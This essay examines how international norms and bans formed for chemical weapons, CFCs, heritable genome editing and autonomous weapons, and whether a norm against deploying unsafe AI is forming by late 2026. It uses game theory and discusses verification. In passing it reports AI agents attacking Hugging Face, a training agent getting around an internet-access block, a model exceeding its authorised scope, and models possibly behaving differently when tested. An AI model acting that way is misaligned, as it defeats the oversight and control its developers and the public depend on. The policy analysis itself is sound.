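Finnemore and Sikkink conceded in 1998 that scholars could not yet explain why norms reach a tipping point, after which many more states adopt them, or predict when it will happen. Their model of a norm's life cycle also has no stage for decline, but support for one of their examples, the ban on anti-personnel land mines, has since declined. The norm had spread quickly among countries that did not expect to need mines. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. But Russia, China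 and the United States never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack.

A state's behaviour alone cannot show whether a norm exists, because a government with no use for a weapon would not use it even without a norm. Compliance is better evidence when the state gives up something it wants. If a government hides or denies a breach, it probably expects disapproval, though it may only fear punishment. Condemnation is the strongest evidence when it comes from states friendly to the offender. Finnemore and Sikkink also look for cases where states justify their conduct. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, it implicitly accepted that using them required a justification.

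### Chemical weapons

Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains at least part of this restraint, since Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate in kind.

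The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and keeping the weapons. It has 193 members, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the sites that members declare. The members have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they declared. The United States finished last, in July 2023, after spending tens of billions of dollars. Members complied even though destruction was expensive, but much of the stockpile was old and would have needed expensive disposal eventually.

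The Chemical Weapons Convention had to define a chemical weapon by its purpose, because the same chlorine that purifies drinking water can be used to attack a town. Inspectors therefore also work from lists of specific chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that have little or no peaceful use.

Outsiders can usually detect a chemical attack, because agents such as sarin leave traces in soil and blood. Proving who did it takes longer, and finding a hidden stockpile is even harder. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia blocked the renewal of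 the team's mandate.

Syria denied the Khan Shaykhun attack, and Russia denied poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Neither claimed a right to use chemical weapons. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats over Salisbury, and the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. These denials and penalties are clear signs that the norm exists, but it did not prevent the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

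Most armies lose little by obeying the ban on chemical weapons, because they can use explosives instead and gas works poorly against soldiers with masks and protective suits. A government is most tempted to use gas when its opponents lack this protection, especially if a powerful ally will shield it from punishment. Iraq was in much the same position in the 1980s. It gassed Iranian troops and, in 1988, thousands of civilians in the Kurdish town of Halabja. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not impose sanctions.

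Researchers disagree about why the norm against chemical weapons formed. Finnemore and Sikkink think norms spread more easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the injury is closely connected to its cause. They also cite Richard Price, who argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that remain legal. In his view, it helped that people associated gas with poison, which earlier rules had already banned.

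### CFCs

Russell's example of states acting on a shared interest is the phase-out of CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member state has since joined, required members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

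CFCs are specific molecules, so there was little room for dispute over their definition. They also had substitutes, though not all were ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but publicly backed international limits in 1986. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, and a ban would prevent rivals from undercutting them with CFCs.

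The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Suppose one such country saves $30 million a year by using CFCs in its refrigerators and makes a profit of $40 million a year from exporting them, but members refuse to import refrigerators that contain CFCs. If members make up half of its export market, staying out costs the country $20 million, which is less than it saves, so it stays out. Once members make up more than three-quarters of the market, the lost profit exceeds the savings and the country does better to join. A trade restriction can therefore produce a tipping point even if nobody's moral views change. Developing countries also received money to switch away from CFCs.

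Breaches were unusually easy to detect because scientists could find illegal production from another country, without entering a factory. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the banned chemical had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around half or more of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions fell sharply by 2019.

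Factories that broke the rules gained a little money, while their governments gained almost nothing. This makes the CFC case a poor test of moral pressure, because most countries would have complied out of self-interest once they had substitutes and faced trade restrictions. Russell's comparison is also limited because DuPont was developing substitutes for CFCs by 1988, whereas AI companies have no proven safe substitute for their current designs.

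### Heritable genome editing

A scientist who edits the DNA of a human embryo and starts a pregnancy with it makes a change that the child's descendants can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that this would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Like Russell's rule for AI, the statement forbade use until somebody had shown it to be safe. It was not law and carried no penalties.

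In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. These couples had a safer alternative, because clinics could already wash the virus from sperm.

He had kept the work from the public and the authorities, and Chinese investigators said he had forged the ethical approval. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans but did not raise the alarm publicly. Once the news came out, more than 120 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter, and the organisers of a second summit also condemned it. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos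 a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

He Jiankui's secrecy and his colleagues' anger suggest that a norm against creating gene-edited babies already existed in 2018. But he announced the births himself in online videos, apparently expecting scientists to come to admire the work. He had hidden it from people who could stop him, which is weaker evidence of shame than hiding it from everyone would have been. His punishment strengthened the norm because it came from his own government, which could have celebrated a Chinese first instead.

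Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly allowed it. The prohibited act is fairly clearly defined, but there are some difficult cases. For example, since 2015 Britain has allowed a treatment that replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria, which changes the DNA a child inherits without editing any genes.

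Few people gain from breaking the norm, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. That may change if embryo editing becomes safe enough to sell as an enhancement. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryos could be edited safely. If it shows that they can, one of the two conditions in the 2015 statement will be met.

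### Autonomous weapons

The campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike, is the closest earlier case to a ban on an AI design. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some of these weapons use no AI. A heat-seeking weapon that fires at anything warm could qualify, while a sophisticated remote-controlled drone would not.

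The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes two tiers of rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and "unpredictable" ones, meaning those with effects that users cannot adequately foresee or control. The second would keep other autonomous weapons legal under restrictions, which might limit what they target or where armies use them. A system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea could fall into the second tier.

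The ban on unpredictable weapons resembles a ban on unsafe design because it applies to a system nobody can adequately predict, even if it has not yet hit the wrong target. Both bans are weakened by the need for states to agree on how much uncertainty is too much. Testing may not settle this, because a drone that identifies tanks correctly in 99 of 100 trials on a test range may do much worse in a town full of tractors.

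Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war already require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. Some, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, add that a machine might eventually obey these laws better than a frightened or vengeful soldier. That is possible, but testing it requires evidence about how the weapons behave in battle, which armies rarely publish. A ban on weapons whose behavior nobody can predict would also allow a machine whose makers had shown that it obeyed the law.

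States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had come to rely on them. Since 2023 a group of government experts has had the task of writing elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 supported it a year later. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

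### The votes and the review conference

Far more than a third of all states already support some kind of rule. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on the subject every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
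| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' draft, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Small changes mean little, since some states miss the vote. The 2024 resolution received 166 votes in the full Assembly, five more than in committee, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The 2025 resolution received 164, eight more than in committee, according to the UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

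Support has stayed level as the resolutions have become more demanding, which is some progress. But the states that matter most have moved toward opposition. The United Nations lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents in 2023, with Israel and North Korea abstaining. By 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China abstained both times and says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", a position the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls calculated ambiguity.

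A country that has no such weapons also gives up nothing by voting for a resolution. The 163 votes show a widely shared opinion, but they are weak evidence that governments would give up a weapon they wanted.

The convention's review conference in Geneva, held every five years, gave states a chance to turn that opinion into negotiations. In October the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted a binding one within a year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed regulation but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a treaty.

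The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The UN secretary-general had wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

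Apart from the problem of speed, armies have a strong reason to keep autonomous weapons, because an enemy can jam the radio link of the obvious substitute, a drone with a human pilot. If jamming stops 70 of every 100 piloted drones and only 40 of every 100 autonomous ones, an army that gives up autonomy needs twice as many drones to hit the same number of targets. It also needs time to train pilots for them. An army would therefore gain most from breaking a ban during a war, when foreign disapproval matters least.

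Breaches would also be hard to prove. The same drone could attack with or without human approval, depending on its software, and the wreckage might look the same either way. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether any of them had selected and killed a person on its own. The expert group's draft could improve the definition, but inspectors would still need a way to find out who, if anyone, had approved a strike.

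Campaigners could work outside the convention and write a treaty without the states that object, as they did for land mines after talks there produced only limited restrictions. Such a treaty would avoid the consensus rule and might stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build large numbers of them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to act before the weapons become established in military practice. The history of blinding lasers supports this advice, because governments find it easier to give up a weapon their armed forces do not yet depend on.

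### The four conditions compared

| Technology | Is it easy to define? | Can others see a breach? | Is there a substitute? | Who gains by defecting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Partly, because many chemicals have peaceful uses | Attacks usually, stockpiles less often | Conventional weapons | Governments attacking unprotected people |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, by measuring the air | Yes, after some development | Factories and smugglers |
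| Heritable genome editing | Mostly | Seldom, unless somebody talks | Embryo testing, for most couples | Scientists seeking fame, and perhaps clinics |
| Autonomous weapons | With difficulty | Seldom | Remote control, except under jamming | Armies at war |

CFCs met all four conditions best, and the agreement on them has worked best. Autonomous weapons meet the conditions least well overall and have no binding agreement of their own. In the cases between these two, who gains from a violation seems to matter more than whether others can detect it. Investigators identified sarin in Syria, but the government there was fighting for survival and had Russia's protection. Embryo editing is much easier to hide, yet few people have had enough to gain from it to risk prison.

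The conditions can also change, partly because of the rules themselves. DuPont had more reason to develop substitutes once it expected limits on CFCs. A longer war or a new jamming device could make autonomous weapons harder to give up, and a jam-resistant radio link could make them easier to give up.

Four cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Even if each condition had only two values, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four. They also differ in other ways, such as the alarm that the discovery of the ozone hole caused in 1985. All four are well known because the campaigns behind them had some success. A fair sample would include failures such as the international temperance movement. Finnemore and Sikkink note that it never reached a tipping point, although many of its organisers also campaigned successfully on other causes.

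Nobody can be sure how well the norm against heritable genome editing has held, because breaches are hard to see. The world knows about He Jiankui's experiment because he wanted people to know, but a clinic that edited an embryo at the parents' request would have good reason to keep quiet. Genome editing is therefore an uncertain counterexample to the claim that a norm can hold only if others can easily see breaches.

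## Is a common norm against deploying unsafe AI forming?

Norms usually start with advocates, and the idea that developers should not deploy unsafe AI has had well-known advocates since at least 2024. It is less clear whether they have persuaded the people who build and govern the most advanced systems, because most of the evidence consists of promises.

### Promises and petitions

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risk. Russell, Bengio, Yao and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among those who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement sets five red lines. An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that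 cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. It should not seek undue power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It also should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely it is to cross the other four lines.

Like Russell, the signatories place the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Governments would register the largest models and training runs. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules strict enough, much like the trade restrictions that helped end the use of CFCs.

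Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to define what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. This is the closest the industry has come to a shared promise not to deploy unsafe AI. But each company sets its own limit, and Stelling and colleagues found that few had stated theirs clearly.

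More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed as a company, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, and their employees' signatures don't bind them.

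The organisers of the Global Call do not endorse any particular red line. They offer examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes the call easier to sign, but it postpones the disagreements. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber risk, the highest level on its own scale, and released it with restrictions. Whether such a release crosses a red line would depend on how the line is worded.

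| Statement | Who made it | Rule most relevant to Astra | Did the release break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement (IDAIS) | Mostly academics | No system able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | Probably |
| Seoul commitments | Companies, including OpenAI | No deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's own limit | Not if the safeguards work |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Scientists, former ministers and campaign groups | As an example, no uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Probably not, since OpenAI restricts access |

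The strictest of these rules comes mostly from academics, who have no product to withdraw.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of early December, governments had neither reached an agreement nor opened formal negotiations on one, so they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The deadline was ambitious, given that diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

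The most obvious forum was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up the year before, together with a panel of 40 scientists. The Dialogue lets governments, companies and researchers exchange views, and its formal outcome is a summary by the co-chairs. It had no mandate to negotiate prohibitions, and military AI was outside its scope. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

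### Washington and Beijing

No norm on advanced AI can achieve much without the United States and China, which are home to nearly all the leading developers. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a second meeting for November and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

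*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the name too. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The incident channel could be useful, but each government can pass on only what it knows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, and a company may not know about its own incidents. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the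 victim.

Experts already differ on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover the Hugging Face attack if the victim were Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The American government might then never have to mention an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

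Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the talks with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, said he expected the November meeting to go further, with the two sides sharing "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. China already tests public chatbots before launch and the United States has a voluntary review, so the two countries could compare results, but a Chinese official checking answers for political content and an American tester looking for hacking skills would learn little from each other.

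United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. The dialogue also depends on the trade talks, and the trade truce expires in January 2027 unless the two governments extend it again.

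### Human control of weapons

The clearest agreement is on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that people must decide whether to use them, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022.

These statements express a shared expectation, but it is easy to meet. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, and a government gives up little military advantage by leaving the decision to a person. The statements also allow machines to influence that decision. If a president receives a software-generated warning that missiles will land in ten minutes, along with a recommended response, a person still decides but may have no time to check whether the software is right.

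Trump and Xi seemed to extend the principle when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in his description he was narrower, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (interview quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

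If an officer launches 200 drones and each then chooses its own target, the operation satisfies Bessent's narrower version, because a person was involved in starting it. The broader version requires a person to take part in each choice of target, if every such choice counts as a military decision. Bessent did not say which version applied or what counted as "major".

The agreement does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control but does not mention military limits. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had said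 how anyone would monitor the agreement.

American policy on related matters has gone the other way. The United States voted against negotiations on autonomous weapons this year. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The command could still keep a person in charge of every strike, but its purpose doesn't suggest that the government is preparing to give up autonomy in weapons. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

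### What companies have held back

OpenAI has given the strongest evidence of restraint, mostly after its own systems misbehaved. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models worked with software tools.

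OpenAI then dropped the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No authority had ordered this, and a delay costs a company money while its competitors keep selling.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons not to release GPT-6.1. A model that ignores its limits is a poor product, and releasing one would have been risky for a company already under investigation. The decision concerned one version of the model, and OpenAI has since published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Competitors did not wait. Google announced its new Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1, though with restricted access at first.

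Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI.

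All these companies therefore accept, at least in public, that deployment of some systems should be delayed, but they have not agreed on which systems or for how long. American antitrust law may be an obstacle to an agreement, since courts can treat competitors who agree to hold back products as an illegal cartel. Governments could remove this obstacle by exempting safety agreements.

### Weaker promises and a critical release

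Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for companies in a close race. Anthropic made the change openly, so it presumably expected little punishment.

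OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and started releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of approved testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI can say it followed the usual logic of frontier safety frameworks by matching its safeguards to the danger. It also presented the restrictions as a condition of the release, which suggests it thought releasing such a model needed a justification. This is some evidence of a norm, but one that lets the developer decide whether its own safeguards are good enough.

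President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Yet Frudd also reports him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Russell's rule would probably not meet that condition, because a developer that must demonstrate the safety of its system before selling it could lose a great deal of money.

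As another reason to keep going, Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that American laboratories need to stay ahead to defend against them. The reported break-ins of 2026 do not support the first claim, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carried them out. The second claim is harder to dismiss, because a defender with the stronger model may find a flaw before an attacker does. But it is a better reason to give defenders the strongest model than to release that model to everyone.

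### The value of trust

Game theory can show why a company might want everyone to hold back from deploying but refuse to be the first to do so. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a system that nobody has shown to be safe. The numbers below measure how well each outcome suits them, with A's result first. T is what a developer gets by deploying alone.

| | B abstains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
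| A abstains | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| A deploys | T, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B abstaining. A's expected payoff is 4p if it abstains and Tp + 2(1 − p) if it deploys.

When T is 3, deploying has an expected value of 2 + p. Abstaining is better if 4p > 2 + p, or when p exceeds two-thirds. With an 80 per cent chance that B abstains, A expects 3.2 from abstaining and 2.8 from deploying. With a 50 per cent chance, it expects 2 from abstaining and 2.5 from deploying. Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both developers do best if both abstain, and each will abstain if it is confident enough that the other will too.

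When T is 5, the expected value of deploying is 2 + 3p and that of abstaining is 4p. Deploying is better for every possible p, so A deploys even if it is certain that B will abstain. B reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 4 by both abstaining. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Gilman described.

A penalty can turn the second game into the first. If a developer that deploys alone faces an expected penalty of 2, T falls from 5 to 3, and abstaining is again best when trust exceeds two-thirds. To produce that expected penalty, the actual penalty must be 4 if an authority catches half of all breaches, or 20 if it catches one in ten. A smaller expected penalty of 1.5 lowers T to 3.5, so abstaining is best only when trust exceeds 80 per cent. An expected penalty below 1 has no effect.

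The result also depends on whom the authority punishes. If the expected penalty of 2 applies to every developer that deploys, even when both do, deploying has an expected value of 3p. This is never more than the 4p from abstaining, so the developers no longer need to trust each other. A law with this effect would therefore be better than an informal norm that companies drop as soon as one competitor breaks it.

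### Which game are the developers playing?

Amodei and Hassabis both said that they would stop if everyone else did, which is how a developer in the assurance game would behave. But a developer in the prisoner's dilemma has reason to make the same promise, because it gains 3 if it persuades its competitor to abstain and then deploys. Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that such promises can be uninformative even in an assurance game. When T is 3, a developer that has already decided to deploy still prefers its competitor to abstain, because it then gets 3 instead of 2.

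Conduct is stronger evidence of a developer's preferences when it involves a sacrifice. Anthropic's new policy makes sense if a developer with a large lead loses less by pausing alone. Suppose a leading developer that abstains while its competitor deploys gets 2.5 instead of 0, because it remains ahead for a while. With T at 3, abstaining then has an expected value of 2.5 + 1.5p, which is always more than the 2 + p from deploying, so the developer would pause even if it didn't trust its competitor. If its lead disappeared, it would again pause only if p were above two-thirds.

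Two developers can also have different incentives because they disagree about the danger. Suppose deploying alone would bring a developer a benefit of 6, and a catastrophe would bring it a loss of 30. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent values deploying alone at 6 − 3 = 3, while one that puts it at about 3 per cent values it at roughly 5. The second developer will deploy whatever the first does. Once the first realises this, it can expect 0 from holding back and 2 from deploying, so it deploys too. A single developer that sees little danger can therefore undo an agreement among more worried ones, unless somebody can penalise it or change its mind. Better evidence about the danger is therefore valuable even before any law exists.

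Extra competitors make trust harder. If a developer has five competitors and one defector would spoil the benefit of abstaining, all five must abstain. Assuming that they decide independently, each must be about 92 per cent likely to abstain for the chance that all five abstain to exceed two-thirds.

Unlike the players in this game, real developers meet again with every new generation of models. Suppose they repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each abstains until the other deploys, then deploys in every later round. A developer that breaks the pattern gets 5 in that round and 2 in each later one, while continued restraint gives it 4 every round. If the game has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing after each round, the expected total from restraint is at least as high as from deploying.

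That reasoning fails if the first company to deploy gains a permanent lead. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after the summit. If he is right, there will be no later round in which to punish the winner. Competitors have so far kept catching up with one another's models, which suggests that ordinary releases don't create a permanent lead. That record is a weaker guide to a system that could do most of the work of building its successor.

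### What one state can detect in another

Governments play a similar game, but no higher authority can penalize them. If they find out that a state has broken an agreement, they can restrict trade with it or resume their own deployments.

A breach is easiest to detect when the model is released publicly. An American official can test a new Chinese model on the day it comes out and complain. But the tests won't show what evidence the developer had before the release, and the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

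Governments can also find very large data centres. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of a site that size. A training run on 10,000 chips, which would be enough for a model like the largest Llama 3.1, needs only about 14 megawatts and could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a dangerous agent or to answer customers' questions.

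Inspectors need cooperation to learn what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the training history the developer had declared. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips had been used in a secret run, checking 300 chips would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would not find those chips if the government had kept them off the register.

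*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. If each had an even chance of exposing a breach and they failed independently, at least one would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a government that planned a breach would try to defeat all six together. Several of the approaches also need years more research.

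Using an AI system inside a company can be as dangerous as releasing it publicly, but is much harder for outsiders to see. The world learned of the Hugging Face attack because it had an outside victim. If the same agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, a foreign government would probably have known nothing about them. METR has studied agents inside four American companies, but only because the companies allowed it. A Chinese inspector would meet far more resistance, since checking a model's safeguards might also reveal how to build the model.

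An agreement without inspections can fail badly even if every important state signs it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or keeping germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.
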